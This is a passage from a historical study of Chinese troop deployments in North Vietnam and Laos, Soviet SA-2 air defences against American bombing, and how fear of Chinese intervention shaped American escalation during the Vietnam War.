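The Chinese engineers who filled bomb craters were a clear case of substitution. But the Chinese gunners who fired at American bombers, and were bombed for it, were combatants in any ordinary sense. China therefore did intervene in combat in North Vietnam, though only from the ground and only against aircraft.

Chinese gunners also took the place of Vietnamese ones. They defended the Yen Bai junction and the Thai Nguyen steelworks, which North Vietnam would otherwise have had to defend itself, and this freed Vietnamese crews and guns to protect Hanoi or the roads further south. Chinese batteries at sites that Hanoi would have left undefended protected those sites but didn't free any Vietnamese crews.

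Whether a patron's soldiers fight is therefore a separate question from whether they free the client's soldiers for other duties. China let its troops shoot at Americans from Vietnamese soil, which was riskier than mending roads, but it held back its pilots, who would have fought in the air and relieved very few Vietnamese. In the spring and summer of 1965 it also ordered its air units near the border not to cross it under any circumstances.

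### Northern Laos

China also sent troops to Laos, where the communist Pathet Lao was fighting the American-backed royal government. In *Chinese soldiers in Laos*, Cui finds a great deal of evidence of these troops, although Villard wrote that neither Vietnamese nor Chinese sources contain any. Cui puts the number who entered between 1961 and 1978 at more than 100,000.

Most of the Chinese troops in Laos arrived after September 1968. Mao had ordered 20,000 men there that August, and companies stayed for one to two years. A force of that size, replaced about every eighteen months until the last units left in April 1978, would add up to somewhat more than 100,000 men, so the total is plausible. The troops built 822 kilometres of roads, set up ten field hospitals and ran a supply service from Yunnan with more than 2,600 vehicles.

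The work was secret. Units called themselves road construction teams and used code names. Recruits learned where they were going only after two months of training, and their families were not told. Engineers wore grey civilian clothes and gunners wore Pathet Lao uniforms.

A 1975 Chinese air force publication credits those gunners with shooting down four American aircraft in ten days in December 1971. Earlier that year, on 14 May, American fighter-bombers had hit a Chinese position at Muang Khoua, a transport hub in the far north. An engineer who helped with the rescue remembered hundreds of dead and wounded, and a truck commander recalled an order to build dozens of coffins. In 2017 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, said that more than 200 Chinese had died in Laos over the whole period.

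Cui relies heavily on interviews and veterans' self-published memoirs because the Chinese archives remain closed. Junior soldiers' accounts are more reliable on individual raids than on total troop numbers. But Xi's statement and the air force publication confirm that Chinese troops served and died there.

China's effort in Laos helped Hanoi less than its work in North Vietnam. The Chinese roads were in northern Laos, far from most of the Vietnamese road network that supplied the war in the South, and mainly served the Pathet Lao. Some traffic continued to North Vietnam through Muang Khoua. But the North Vietnamese had distrusted China's role in Laos since the early 1960s, and the two armies kept to separate areas.

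### Repair and deterrence

Zhai cites Whiting's finding that Chinese troops in North Vietnam wore regular uniforms and let American intelligence detect them through aerial photographs and radio intercepts. They also built a large base complex at Yen Bai. None of this helped with work such as repairing bridges, but it makes sense as extended deterrence, which means protecting a third party by making an enemy fear war with the protector.

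The Chinese troops gave North Vietnam only limited protection. Rolling Thunder went on for more than three years while they were there. They may have deterred an invasion, which never came, but Beijing was also sending Washington warnings and American leaders remembered the Korean War, so the troops' own effect cannot be isolated.

Disguised troops could still deter an enemy. The Americans knew about the Chinese in Laos, because Voice of America had reported an air attack on 400 of them in 1968. The troops' grey clothes let governments avoid publicly admitting what they already knew. Thailand gave up a plan to cut one of the roads by seizing strongholds near its border, and Cui thinks this was probably to avoid fighting the Chinese army.

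Deterrence could also free soldiers. If Hanoi trusted China to meet an invasion, it could send divisions south that it would otherwise have kept at home. If this had released a quarter of the 1964 army, the gain would have been 75,000 men. The highest count of the gain from Chinese labour and air defence is 64,000 after deductions. No source gives the number of divisions Hanoi released for this reason.

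### The withdrawal

The United States stopped bombing North Vietnam at the start of November 1968. On 17 November Mao suggested to Pham Van Dong, North Vietnam's prime minister, that China might withdraw some of its troops. Xiao and Zhang read this as displeasure at Hanoi's peace talks with Washington, while Villard links the withdrawal to the end of the bombing. The timing fits both explanations. The gunners had gone by March 1969, and China completed the withdrawal in July 1970.

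Zhai gives a later date, August 1973, for the departure of the last Chinese troops. He includes minesweeping units, which probably arrived after American aircraft mined North Vietnam's harbours in 1972, so the two dates need not conflict. Most of the force left during a lull in the bombing, when North Vietnam needed it least. If Mao had withdrawn it in 1967, Hanoi would have had to find its own engineers and gun crews while its railways were under attack.

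## Soviet missiles and fighters in the air war

North Vietnam could not build the weapons it needed to fight American jets, so it relied on the Soviet Union for them. According to Drenkowski and Grau's *Patterns and Predictability*, the Soviet leadership agreed on 17 November 1964 to send more aircraft, radars, guns and air defence systems. The best known was the S-75, a radar-guided missile fired from the ground, which NATO called the SA-2.

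Guided missiles make a defender more dependent on a patron than rifles do. The Viet Minh had captured many of their rifles, but North Vietnam could not get guided missiles that way. The defender needs the patron for new missiles, spare parts and, at first, operators. Countries along the supply route can also hold up deliveries, as China did with some Soviet shipments in 1965. The patron also decides how good a weapon to send. The SA-2 had first appeared in 1957, and *Archie to SAM* (Werrell, 2005) calls the Soviet equipment in Vietnam second-rate.

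### How an SA-2 site worked

An SA-2 battalion had six launchers, 18 missiles, two main radars, generators and a computer. According to Nalty's *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, about 25 vehicles could move all of it. A crew could pack up a site in about four hours.

A long-range radar, which the Americans called Spoon Rest, found aircraft up to 185 kilometres away. The crew then used a guidance radar called Fan Song, which had about a third of that range. It could follow one aircraft while searching for others. Locking on to a target and launching took about 75 seconds.

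The missile was 10.6 metres long, weighed more than two tons and flew at almost four times the speed of sound. The Fan Song radar tracked both the aircraft and a beacon on the missile, the computer calculated where they would meet, and a ground transmitter radioed steering commands to the missile. About 23 seconds after launch, another command armed the warhead, which exploded when its fuze sensed that the aircraft was near. The warhead could destroy a plane 45 to 60 metres away.

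The early SA-2 could not hit anything below about 900 metres or within nine kilometres of the launcher, and it was too heavy to follow a sharp turn. Its crew had to transmit radio signals to aim it, so an aircraft with the right receiver could detect the site and often the launch.

### Missiles, guns and MiGs

Anti-aircraft guns covered the low altitudes that the SA-2 could not. In early 1965 American pilots flew in fast and low, as they had practised for nuclear war, and climbed just before bombing. Because of intense gunfire, they began approaching at 4,500 to 6,000 metres, above the reach of most guns, but the SA-2 made that height dangerous too. Pilots who dived to escape a missile, or flew low to avoid radar, came within range of machine guns and light cannon. These weapons caused 90 per cent of American losses between March and December 1965.

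Controllers on the ground used the radar network to guide MiG fighters towards American formations, which they attacked once at high speed before leaving. A fighter-bomber carrying a full load could not manoeuvre well enough to fight a MiG, so its crew often dropped the bombs before reaching the target, and the MiG could spoil the raid without hitting anything.

North Vietnam's air defences grew quickly. In July 1964 the country had only four radars that could aim guns. *Rolling Thunder to Linebacker* (White, 2014) reports that during 1965 the defences expanded from 12 anti-aircraft regiments to 21, from one fighter regiment to three and from two radar regiments to four. Chinese divisions added guns in the far north.

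Of about 1,100 American aircraft lost over North Vietnam during the war, Werrell attributes 72 per cent to gunfire, 19 per cent to missiles and 8 per cent to MiGs. These shares understate the missiles' effect, because some of the aircraft hit by gunfire were flying low to avoid missiles.

### The contest from 1965 to 1968

On 24 July 1965 four American F-4 Phantoms were escorting bombers at 7,000 metres, about 70 kilometres west of Hanoi. The crew of an electronic reconnaissance plane radioed that they had detected an SA-2 radar. Shortly afterwards one of the pilots saw two missiles rising towards the formation. The first destroyed one Phantom and damaged the other three. One of the two men in the lost aircraft apparently died, and the other spent almost eight years as a prisoner.

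The Americans had watched the sites being built since April but had not attacked them, partly because they feared killing Soviet personnel. John McNaughton, an assistant to the Secretary of Defense, thought North Vietnam was bluffing and would not fire the missiles. Three days after the loss, 46 fighter-bombers attacked two sites but, according to the CIA, hit the wrong targets. Gunners shot down three of the aircraft, and two more were lost in a collision.

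American pilots learned that they could dodge an SA-2 if they saw it in time. They dived towards it, waited for it to turn after them and then pulled up sharply. This worked best in clear weather, so they avoided flying just above cloud.

The Americans also tried jamming the radars from a distance with converted bombers called EB-66s. North Vietnam moved its missiles forward and sent MiGs after the jammers, forcing them back over Laos and the Gulf of Tonkin, where they were less effective. In February 1966 missile crews shot down a related aircraft, an RB-66C, despite its jamming. They had followed it on several radars and engaged it late, so that the missile site was exposed only briefly.

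In November 1965 the US Air Force began flying Wild Weasels, fighters that could locate missile radars. The following spring they began firing the Shrike, a missile that homed in on a radar's signal. Vietnamese crews switched off their radars before the Shrike arrived, or turned one on briefly to make the Americans waste a missile. Later they also aimed their SA-2 missiles by eye, which required good visibility. The share of Shrikes that hit a radar fell from 28 per cent in 1966 to 18 per cent in early 1967.

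The jamming pod, a container of electronics carried under a fighter, proved more effective. When several aircraft flew in formation with their pods on, Fan Song operators struggled to pick out a target, and the Americans could fly at 3,000 to 5,000 metres, above the range of the lighter guns. The Air Force adopted pods in January 1967, but the Navy did not. In the most heavily defended region, missiles caused half of the Air Force's losses in 1966. In the first nine months of 1967 they caused about 16 per cent of the Air Force's losses, but still half of the Navy's. The two services used different routes and tactics, so the pods may not explain the whole difference.

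Vietnamese missile crews responded by aiming at the jamming. This told them the aircraft's direction but not its distance, so they missed more often. MiGs also attacked the tight formations that the pods required. In January 1967 American fighters ambushed the MiGs and shot down seven without losing any of their own. The seven were MiG-21s, North Vietnam's most modern fighter, and made up about half of its MiG-21 force. Later that year many of the surviving MiGs took shelter in southern China.

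Launches averaged about 30 a month at first and 270 a month between July 1966 and October 1967. These periods do not match calendar years exactly. As the table shows, the crews needed more missiles each year to shoot down an aircraft.

| Period | SA-2 battalions | Launches | Launches per aircraft shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1 | about 30 a month | 18 |
| 1966 | 25 | 30 a month, then 270 from July | 35 |
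| 1967 | 30 | 270 a month until October | 57 |
| 1968, to the end of March | 35–40 | 220 a month | 107 |

White, drawing on the Vietnamese official history, counts two regiments by the end of 1965, so Werrell's single battalion must refer to the first months of that year. Over the entire period, Americans observed between 5,366 and 6,037 missile launches and lost between 115 and 128 aircraft to the missiles.

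In Smithsonian magazine's *The Missile Men of North Vietnam*, a former fire-control officer, Nguyen Dinh Kien, recalls Soviet advisers saying that each SA-2 missile cost the equivalent of $100,000. A Phantom cost about $2 million, as much as 20 missiles. At those prices the SA-2 roughly paid for itself in 1965, but by 1968 it took missiles worth more than $10 million to shoot down one aircraft. North Vietnam could afford this because the Soviet Union supplied the missiles. The comparison leaves out the trained pilots the Americans lost and what they spent on avoiding the missiles.

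### Soviet crews and Vietnamese crews

Soviet crews probably fired the first missiles. Nguyen Van Phiet, who later became a lieutenant general, went to the Soviet Union in 1965 with about 1,000 other Vietnamese and trained for nine months, 14 hours a day. Even if they started on New Year's Day, they finished no earlier than the end of September, two months after a missile first shot down a Phantom. Other Vietnamese may have trained earlier, but Drenkowski and Grau confirm that Soviet personnel sometimes took part in combat. The Soviets wore North Vietnamese uniforms.

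About 15,000 Soviet personnel served in Indochina in all, mostly to train the Vietnamese to use Soviet equipment. The much larger number of Chinese troops mostly did work that the Vietnamese already knew how to do.

By October 1966 Phiet was commanding a crew south-west of Hanoi, and his Soviet advisers watched him give the order to fire. He remembers hitting an F-105 fighter-bomber on 22 October. American records show no such loss that day, but one exploded south of Hanoi the day before, so he may have misremembered the date. Kien trained for only four months. Soviet technicians visited his battalion about once a month to check the equipment and answer questions.

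By 1972 Vietnamese crews were doing the fighting. Colonel-General Anatoliy Khyupenen, who led the Soviet air defence advisers in Hanoi, criticised their performance in a long report on the battles of that December. He thought they had too little training in firing through jamming. Some mistook groups of B-52 heavy bombers for fighters and let them pass. Others fired one or two missiles at a target when the rule was three. Vietnamese crews had been trained to replace Soviet ones in a few years, but the missiles and radars still had to come from the Soviet Union.

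### The air battles of 1972

President Johnson stopped bombing most of North Vietnam in the spring of 1968 and the rest that autumn. When the Americans resumed large-scale bombing in May 1972, in a campaign called Linebacker, they had laser-guided bombs, which pilots could release from above the range of the lighter anti-aircraft guns. They also dropped chaff, strips of material that reflect radar and hide aircraft. William Momyer, who had commanded the air force in Vietnam, noted that only one of seven losses to missiles occurred inside a corridor of chaff.

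North Vietnam's pilots had improved during the pause. By White's count, MiGs caused 7 per cent of American losses over the North in 1967 and 26 per cent during Linebacker. All but one of the 25 aircraft they shot down belonged to the Air Force. Unlike the Air Force, the Navy had started training its crews in mock dogfights against unfamiliar aircraft. In August a new American control centre began warning Air Force pilots where the MiGs were, and the balance turned in their favour.

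The Americans also mined North Vietnam's ports in May. White thinks this left the missile crews short of missiles by October, and launches did decline towards the end of Linebacker. But the crews fired hundreds more in December, so they must have either received new supplies after the campaign ended or saved more than he supposes.

In December Nixon sent B-52s against Hanoi and Haiphong in Operation Linebacker II, hoping to restart peace talks. Soviet engineers had designed the SA-2 to destroy large bombers that flew high and straight, but for most of the war it had been used against agile fighters. *To Hanoi and Back* (Thompson 2000) explains that American fears of Chinese intervention had largely kept the B-52s away from the North.

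American tactics made the defenders' task easier. For the first three nights, from 18 December, successive waves of bombers flew the same route at the same heights. Their crews tested the jammers before reaching enemy territory, which gave North Vietnam about half an hour's warning. After dropping its bombs, each B-52 made a steep turn that pointed its jamming antennas away from the missile sites. Vietnamese crews fired salvos at the turning point and switched on their guidance radars only for the last five to ten seconds. They also used a radar on a frequency the Americans had not expected and could not at first jam.

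The Air Force lost nine B-52s in three nights, six of them on the third. It then sent fewer bombers, varied their routes and spread more chaff. It avoided Hanoi for three nights. When it returned on 26 December, it sent 120 B-52s to attack Hanoi and other targets from several directions within 15 minutes, and lost only two. It lost none on the last two nights of bombing.

Khyupenen claims that the missile crews fired 244 missiles at B-52s and destroyed 31. The Vietnamese claim 34 B-52s in all, and the official American figure is 15. Drenkowski, who flew B-52s and fighters in the war, and Grau estimate that the real number was 22 to 27, because the Air Force did not count bombers that landed but never flew again. Those bombers would explain only part of the difference between the American and Vietnamese figures.

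The two sides disagree even more about how many missiles were fired. The Soviet figures for all American aircraft add up to about 320, while Werrell gives 1,285. Thirty-six battalions with 18 missiles each would have had about 650, so to fire 1,285 they would have had to use up their stocks and refill them within 11 nights. Pilots may have reported the same missile several times in the dark. Werrell also believes that North Vietnam had run out of missiles by 29 December, which is hard to reconcile with the Soviet figure unless stocks were already low.

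### How many aircraft the missiles shot down

Vietnam claims that its missile crews shot down 788 American aircraft with about 5,880 missiles, or seven to eight per aircraft. American records confirm about 205 losses to missiles. Werrell's percentages support the American figure, since 19 per cent of 1,100 is 209. The Vietnamese missile count and the American loss count together give 28 or 29 missiles per aircraft.

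American crews, however, counted many more launches. Werrell's figures add up to between 9,400 and 10,100 launches in Rolling Thunder and the two Linebacker campaigns, with 179 to 192 aircraft shot down.

| Who counted the missiles | Who counted the aircraft | Missiles per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam: 5,880 | Vietnam: 788 | 7–8 |
| Vietnam: 5,880 | United States: about 205 | 28–29 |
| United States: 9,400–10,100 | United States: 179–192 | just over 50 |

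The American count of aircraft lost is much more credible. An air force knows which of its planes failed to return, even if it leaves out some that landed as wrecks. If the Vietnamese count were right, missiles would have caused more than 70 per cent of losses over the North, leaving far too few to attribute to anti-aircraft guns. The Vietnamese could have overcounted because several batteries firing at one formation could each claim the same aircraft, and a missile exploding near a plane could look like a hit.

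The Vietnamese were better placed to count the missiles fired, because they knew how many they had taken from their own stores. They also had a reason to give a low number, since it made their crews look more skilful. The true average was probably between 29 and 50 missiles per aircraft shot down. American sources also disagree. Werrell gives 46 aircraft lost to missiles during Linebacker, while White's percentages work out to only about 28, partly because the two cover different periods.

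### The price of a raid

The defences greatly increased American losses but did not stop the bombing. In 1967, the worst year, the Americans lost 321 aircraft over the North, or one for every 591 flights by White's calculation. They could replace losses at that rate. Johnson cut back the bombing in 1968 after the Tet offensive in the South, not because the missiles had made it impossible.

Counts of aircraft shot down leave out most of the burden that air defences placed on the Americans. Between April and October 1972 the Air Force flew 9,315 missions over North Vietnam, but only 2,346 attacked targets on the ground. The others, about three for every attack mission, escorted the bombers, spread chaff, jammed radars or hunted missile sites. The total excludes refuelling tankers. MiGs and guns would have required some of this support even without the SA-2.

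Bombing from higher up also reduced accuracy. By one estimate, the typical miss grew from under 90 metres to more than 150 metres after pilots changed their tactics to avoid gunfire. In the South, the Soviet SA-7, a small shoulder-fired missile, had a similar effect in 1972. Communist troops fired 351 of them and shot down 26 aircraft, and the Americans had to fly higher and stop using some slower planes.

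American countermeasures clearly saved aircraft, but nobody knows how many. One Air Force officer estimated that electronic jamming and similar methods cut losses by 25 per cent, while a Navy officer said 80 per cent. The missiles may also have kept some bombers away. Werrell notes that nobody wanted to risk the B-52s, which the United States needed for nuclear war, over North Vietnam's defences, though fear of China was also a reason.

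North Vietnam came closest to stopping the bombers on the third night of Linebacker II. After the first wave lost three B-52s, American commanders called off the second but sent the third. Werrell puts the loss rate that night at 6.8 per cent. At that rate, a force that flew every night would lose about half its bombers in ten nights. The Americans avoided such losses by changing tactics, while North Vietnam used up missiles it could not make.

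## Fear of Chinese intervention as a limit on American escalation

The United States bombed North Vietnam for much of the period from 1965 to 1972 but never invaded it, and many historians think it held back because it feared war with China. Soviet missiles could inflict losses on air raids, but they could not have stopped a ground invasion.

If so, China was practising extended deterrence, which is harder than protecting oneself. Any attacker expects a country to fight for its own cities, but it may doubt that China would risk Shanghai to save Hanoi. In the simplest version, an American president would decide against an invasion if

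chance that China fights × cost of war with China > gain from invading

If the harm from war with China would be twenty times the possible gain from invading North Vietnam, any chance of war above 5 per cent would make the expected harm greater than the gain. So China could deter an invasion by convincing Washington that it might fight, even if Washington thought it probably wouldn't.

The claim that fear of China protected Hanoi has four premises:

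1. American leaders expected an invasion of the North to bring China into the war.
2. The expectation was reasonable.
3. It kept them from steps they would otherwise have taken.
4. Those steps would have hurt Hanoi badly.

A Chinese bluff that American leaders believed would have protected Hanoi just as well as a sincere threat. Whether their fear was reasonable matters for judging those leaders and for guessing what would have happened if they had ignored it.

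### The memory of Korea

In 1950 Zhou Enlai warned the United States, through India's ambassador, that China would not stand by if American forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea and approached the Chinese border. American forces did both, and a small Chinese force attacked them in October and early November, probably as a warning. The Americans still thought a massive assault unlikely. According to *Washington Deterred*, the Chinese were badly short of equipment, but they attacked by surprise and at night, split General Douglas MacArthur's overextended forces and drove them into a long retreat.

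In July 1965, when President Johnson was deciding whether to send many more troops to South Vietnam, he asked his military chiefs whether that might bring in China and the Soviet Union. The army chief of staff, Harold Johnson, did not think so. According to the notes of the meeting, the president replied that MacArthur hadn't thought so either.

He sent the troops anyway, so the fear did not stop him from fighting in the South. But if he worried about China when deciding whether to reinforce South Vietnam, he must have worried more about invading the North, which borders China.

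American officials did not all agree about the danger. *China Avoiding Direct War*, a June 1966 Reuters report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, says the government's top China experts thought a purge of senior Chinese communists had made direct intervention less likely. Still, Zhai considers the prospect of another Korea a major reason Johnson escalated gradually. Johnson tried to keep each step below the level that would bring China in.

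### The warnings of 1965

On 25 March 1965 the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, announced that China would send people to fight alongside the South Vietnamese if needed. Zhou complained a week later that the Americans had dismissed the offer as lip service, though at other times they said they were unsure whether China would enter the war.

Zhou was speaking in Karachi to Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, who was due to visit Washington. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Excerpt from a Conversation between Zhou Enlai and Pakistani President Ayub Khan* (1965) records the message Zhou asked him to deliver, which was that China would not provoke a war with the United States, meant what it said, and was prepared. As proof of the first point, Zhou said that China had never used force to recover Taiwan, and as proof of the second he recalled the warning it had sent through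 India before entering the Korean War. He added that this time the friend carrying the message was Pakistan, and the Chinese note-taker recorded general laughter.

Ayub thought the Americans already believed that China would send troops if the United States pressed too hard. He said they were unsure how far the Soviet Union would go. He may have been flattering Zhou, his guest, but he had no obvious reason to bring up the Soviet Union, which Zhou did not want to discuss.

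Zhou also rejected the idea that China would stay out if the Americans left it alone. In regular ambassadors' talks in Warsaw, American diplomats had told the Chinese that the United States did not want to fight China. Zhou saw this as an attempt to isolate Vietnam. In *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai and the President of Pakistan* (1965), a fuller version of the conversation from the Chinese Foreign Ministry, he says that China would help as long as Hanoi or the southern communists asked, and that if the Americans bombed China, the Chinese would use other means on the ground, because "war has no boundaries".

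Zhai lists four points in Zhou's message, the last of which is the warning about boundaries. In both transcripts, Zhou sums up his message in three points and makes the remark about boundaries separately. Zhai's wording closely matches a statement Zhou gave to a Pakistani newspaper in April 1966, so Zhai may have combined the two.

Ayub could not deliver the message as planned because his American visit was postponed. At the end of May China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, asked the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing to pass it on. Zhai writes that Washington did not overlook it. American aircraft had been bombing the North under tight restrictions since February, so the message cannot have caused those restrictions, though it may have helped to keep them in place.

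China's public threats became more limited. In February 1966 a Beijing broadcast accused the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, of threatening a "big war". According to The Harvard Crimson's *China Says Rusk Wants Big War*, the broadcast said that China would fight if the war reached its mainland, but did not say that it would send troops to Vietnam. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that the two governments had reached a tacit understanding, mainly through public signals, to limit their involvement. This fits their conduct, as the Americans kept their ground troops out of the North and China kept its pilots out of the fighting.

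### Mao's assurances and his "empty talk"

In private, Mao at first promised to send troops if the United States attacked North Vietnam. In June 1964 he told the North's chief of staff that they would cross the border as volunteers. A month later he told another Vietnamese delegation that after such an attack the matter would no longer be theirs alone.

The Gulf of Tonkin incident, a clash at sea in early August, made an attack more likely. Congress then authorised Johnson to use force, and Mao became more careful. According to Shao and Zhang's *Reassessment of Beijing's economic and military aid to Hanoi's War*, he told Le Duan on 13 August that for the time being Chinese troops would go only as far as the border provinces. Beijing moved units into Yunnan, Guangxi, Guangdong and Hunan because it thought it had stationed too few troops near the border at the start of the Korean War. It also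 moved four air divisions and an anti-aircraft division close to Vietnam. In October Mao told Pham Van Dong that the Chinese air force and navy would stay inactive apart from training, and advised the Vietnamese not to be provocative.

The troops on the border could enter Vietnam quickly but did not have to, so they could threaten the Americans without committing China to anything.

Mao's admission in January 1965 that his promises of troops had been "empty talk" seems to show that he was bluffing. Shao and Zhang quote the phrase from a Chinese collection of his military papers, but it does not appear in Edgar Snow's published version of the conversation. Snow explains in *Interview with Mao* that he took no notes, checked his memory with someone who had kept a written record, and agreed not to quote Mao directly. He may have chosen to leave the phrase out, or the Chinese may have asked him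 to.

Even the remarks that Snow published were damaging. Mao told him that China's armies would not cross its borders to fight, and that the Chinese would fight only if the United States attacked China. He said it was criminal for a country to fight beyond its borders. He also said that China had no troops in South-East Asia, which was probably untrue if Cui is right that Chinese troops had been entering Laos since 1961.

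Mao said China sometimes bluffed by making a loud noise, as it had around Quemoy and Matsu, islands off its coast that the Chinese Nationalists held. He said a few shots there had brought American warships hurrying from the Mediterranean and San Francisco, and the ships had found nothing to do when they arrived.

American officials could read Mao's interview with Snow. According to *Conversation with American Journalist Edgar Snow* (1965), a Chinese translation, the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* began printing it on 4 February. Three days later American aircraft struck North Vietnam in what Washington called a reprisal for an attack on its barracks. Nothing suggests that the interview prompted the raid, but anyone in Washington who thought China was bluffing could have cited Mao's own words.

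### What China was prepared to do

China's behaviour changed that spring. In the interview Mao had said there need not be war in North Vietnam, because Rusk had ruled it out. Two days later the Chinese military had ordered its forces not to attack American aircraft that entered Chinese airspace. Mao cancelled the order after American planes flew over the Chinese island of Hainan on 8 and 9 April. In June the first Chinese support troops entered North Vietnam.

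China was also spending heavily in case of war. In April 1964 the military had warned in a report that bombers could easily reach 14 big cities that held about 60 per cent of the country's civil machinery industry and 52 per cent of its defence industry. In August Mao ordered a huge programme, the Third Front, to build factories and railways in the interior, and he was willing to tear up other railway lines if the programme ran short of rails. Zhai reports that the provinces' part of the programme received three billion yuan, less than 5 per cent of what the national part received, so the national part must have exceeded 60 billion.

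China probably spent too much on the Third Front for it to be a bluff. The spending is evidence that Mao feared an attack on China, but not that he was willing to fight for Hanoi.

The best evidence on Hanoi is the agreement that the Chinese and North Vietnamese chiefs of staff reached in June 1965, which was looser than Mao's promises in 1964. If American ground troops attacked the North, China's army would serve as a strategic reserve and conduct operations "whenever necessary". In a HistoryNet article, Villard uses Chinese research from the 1990s to give a more precise account, in which China's response depended on how far north the Americans went.

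| American step | China's planned response | Did the United States do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing the North | Support, with the North Vietnamese doing the fighting | Yes |
| Air and naval support for a South Vietnamese attack on the North | Air and naval forces | No |
| Invading only the southern part of the North | As much military aid as Hanoi needed, but no combat troops | No |
| Invading the northern part, or bombing southern China | Combat troops | No |

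These plans are less certain than they look. In June the two sides had agreed on several ways for Chinese pilots to join the air war, but China never sent any, so it might have backed out of a ground war too.

Hanoi would also have had to ask for Chinese troops, since Liu Shaoqi had told Le Duan that they would not come uninvited. Giap apparently did not want them. According to another HistoryNet article, which draws on translated Vietnamese sources, he expected the North to fight alone because it would not place its army under Chinese control. He might have changed his mind if American tanks had approached Hanoi, as North Korea's leaders did when the Americans were about to overrun them.

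China had strong reasons to keep its word. Radchenko, in *The Vietnam War and the Sino-Soviet Split*, argues that Beijing's claim to lead the communist world depended on its credibility as an ally. An American army in the Red River delta would also have been close to the Chinese border, as American troops in Korea were when China intervened in 1950. Villard concludes that China would likely have intervened if American troops had approached Hanoi. That seems right, and it makes the American fear of marching on Hanoi reasonable.

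### Harry Summers's criticism

Harry Summers, a US Army colonel, argued in *On Strategy* (1982) that the United States let China bluff it for most of the war. He thought the Americans had deterred themselves out of fear of another Korea, and that they put their effort into fighting guerrillas in the South when they should have cut the South off from the North. He favoured placing American troops along the Demilitarized Zone and across Laos to block the routes that PAVN soldiers used.

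The plans, border deployments and 1964 promises described in the Chinese documents suggest that China was not simply bluffing about the area around Hanoi. But Summers's line would have run hundreds of kilometres south of there. On Villard's account, China would not have sent combat troops even if the Americans had invaded the southern part of the North, so it had less reason to fight over a line even further south. The documents therefore suggest that a march on Hanoi would have been very dangerous but that Summers's plan was feasible, at least as far as China was concerned.

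American leaders did not have those documents, though. They could see Chinese divisions near the border and hear Zhou say that nobody could draw a line once a war began to spread. The distinction between the southern and northern parts of North Vietnam is much clearer now than it was in 1965. They could have tested China's intentions with a small landing, but the last American test of that kind, the advance through North Korea, had brought China into the war.

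### The steps Johnson did not take

Johnson ruled out a ground invasion of the North and restricted the bombing. For most of Rolling Thunder, pilots could not attack within 25 to 30 nautical miles (46 to 56 kilometres) of the Chinese border without special permission. Other restricted zones surrounded Hanoi and Haiphong.

Thompson records that the Air Force wanted from the start to send B-52 bombers against airfields, oil depots, Haiphong and Hanoi. Johnson kept all aircraft well away from the big cities for months, then let only smaller fighter-bombers attack targets near them. After eighteen months of bombing, North Vietnam's airfields and main port were still largely undamaged. China also built airfields on its side of the border where Hanoi's fighters could shelter and be repaired, and the Americans did not bomb those.

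Johnson's government had considered going further. *SNIE 10 12 65* (1965), an American intelligence estimate, examines a bombing programme that would have included mining the main ports from the air, with enough warning for ships to leave. Nixon mined the ports more than six years later.

Fear of China does not explain all of these limits. Haiphong was full of foreign ships, including Soviet ones, and a bomb or mine that sank one could have caused a crisis with Moscow. Evidence for this includes Ayub's remark that the Americans were watching the Soviet Union more closely than China. The limits near the Chinese border are much easier to attribute to fear of China.

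Johnson also had a reason not to invade the North that was unrelated to China or the Soviet Union. His stated aim was to make Hanoi stop supporting the war in the South, and he did not need to occupy the North if bombing could do that. An invasion would also have needed a large army, and commanders in the South already needed the troops being sent there. The intelligence estimate was based on an assumed 219,000 American ground troops in South Vietnam, rising to at least 347,000 by September 1966. Zhou had told Ayub that the Americans could send three divisions at most, so Beijing had badly underestimated how many troops they would commit to the South.

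Without the fear of China, Johnson would probably have bombed more of the North sooner. Whether he would have invaded is much less certain.

### Would the steps have hurt Hanoi?

According to the second HistoryNet article, Giap thought that if the Americans invaded North Vietnam, the North would probably lose what it had won in the South. He told his commanders to press the Americans hard without provoking them into "launching a ground war in North Vietnam, no matter how limited". The article concludes that the United States missed a chance in 1965 to threaten a limited invasion. The threat might have kept PAVN divisions at home without American troops crossing the border.

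The case for heavier bombing is weaker, but the delay clearly helped Hanoi. By the time the Americans attacked its oil depots in the summer of 1966, Hanoi had moved much of the fuel into barrels scattered around the country. The delay also gave it time to build up its air defences. The historian John Garver, whom Zhai quotes, concludes that Beijing "contributed substantially to Hanoi's eventual victory" by encouraging gradual escalation.

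Heavier bombing in 1965 might have failed to stop the war. North Vietnam had little industry to lose, and its weapons came from abroad. Bombing could destroy those weapons only after they arrived, and closing Haiphong would have left the railways from China open. The communist forces in the South were also mostly fighting in small units then, which use much less fuel and ammunition than an army with tanks.

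### The mining of Haiphong, May 1972

Nixon took one of the steps that Johnson had avoided. In May 1972, during the PAVN's conventional offensive in the South, American aircraft mined the approaches to Haiphong and other ports. The mines had timers, which gave foreign ships a few days to leave. Aircraft then bombed the railways and much else in the North.

China responded to the closing of the ports mainly by giving Hanoi other ways to get supplies. It sent minesweepers to help clear the ports and built a pipeline to carry fuel across the border, but it did not send combat troops. Shao and Zhang list 1972 as one of four peak years for Chinese aid.

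This is only limited evidence that China had been bluffing all along, because the situation had changed in several ways since 1965. Most American troops had left Vietnam, so Beijing no longer had to worry that the mining would lead to an invasion that brought an American army to its border. China now regarded the Soviet Union as the greater danger, and Nixon had visited Beijing in February. Hanoi had also become wary of Chinese troops. A study by Kosal Path, which Shao and Zhang cite, found that Hanoi had rejected a Chinese offer of volunteers for building projects in 1970.

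Mining had also become more useful to the United States. South Vietnam was in danger of losing the war that spring, and its attackers needed a steady supply of fuel and shells. In 1965 the same mines would have hurt Hanoi less, and Johnson would have been more afraid of the response.

China did not break its word. The June 1965 agreement provided for Chinese forces if the Americans invaded the North or used their ships and aircraft to support a South Vietnamese attack on it, but not if they imposed a blockade. Mao said when he withdrew Chinese troops in 1968 that they would come back if Hanoi needed them (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Discussion between Mao Zedong and Pham Van Dong*, 1968), and Chinese minesweeping crews did come.

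Johnson probably could have closed Haiphong without a war with China, as Nixon did in 1972, though he would still have had to worry about Soviet ships. Nixon never tested the more serious threat, that China would intervene if the United States invaded the North, because even in 1972 he did not send American soldiers there.

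## Dependence on two rival patrons

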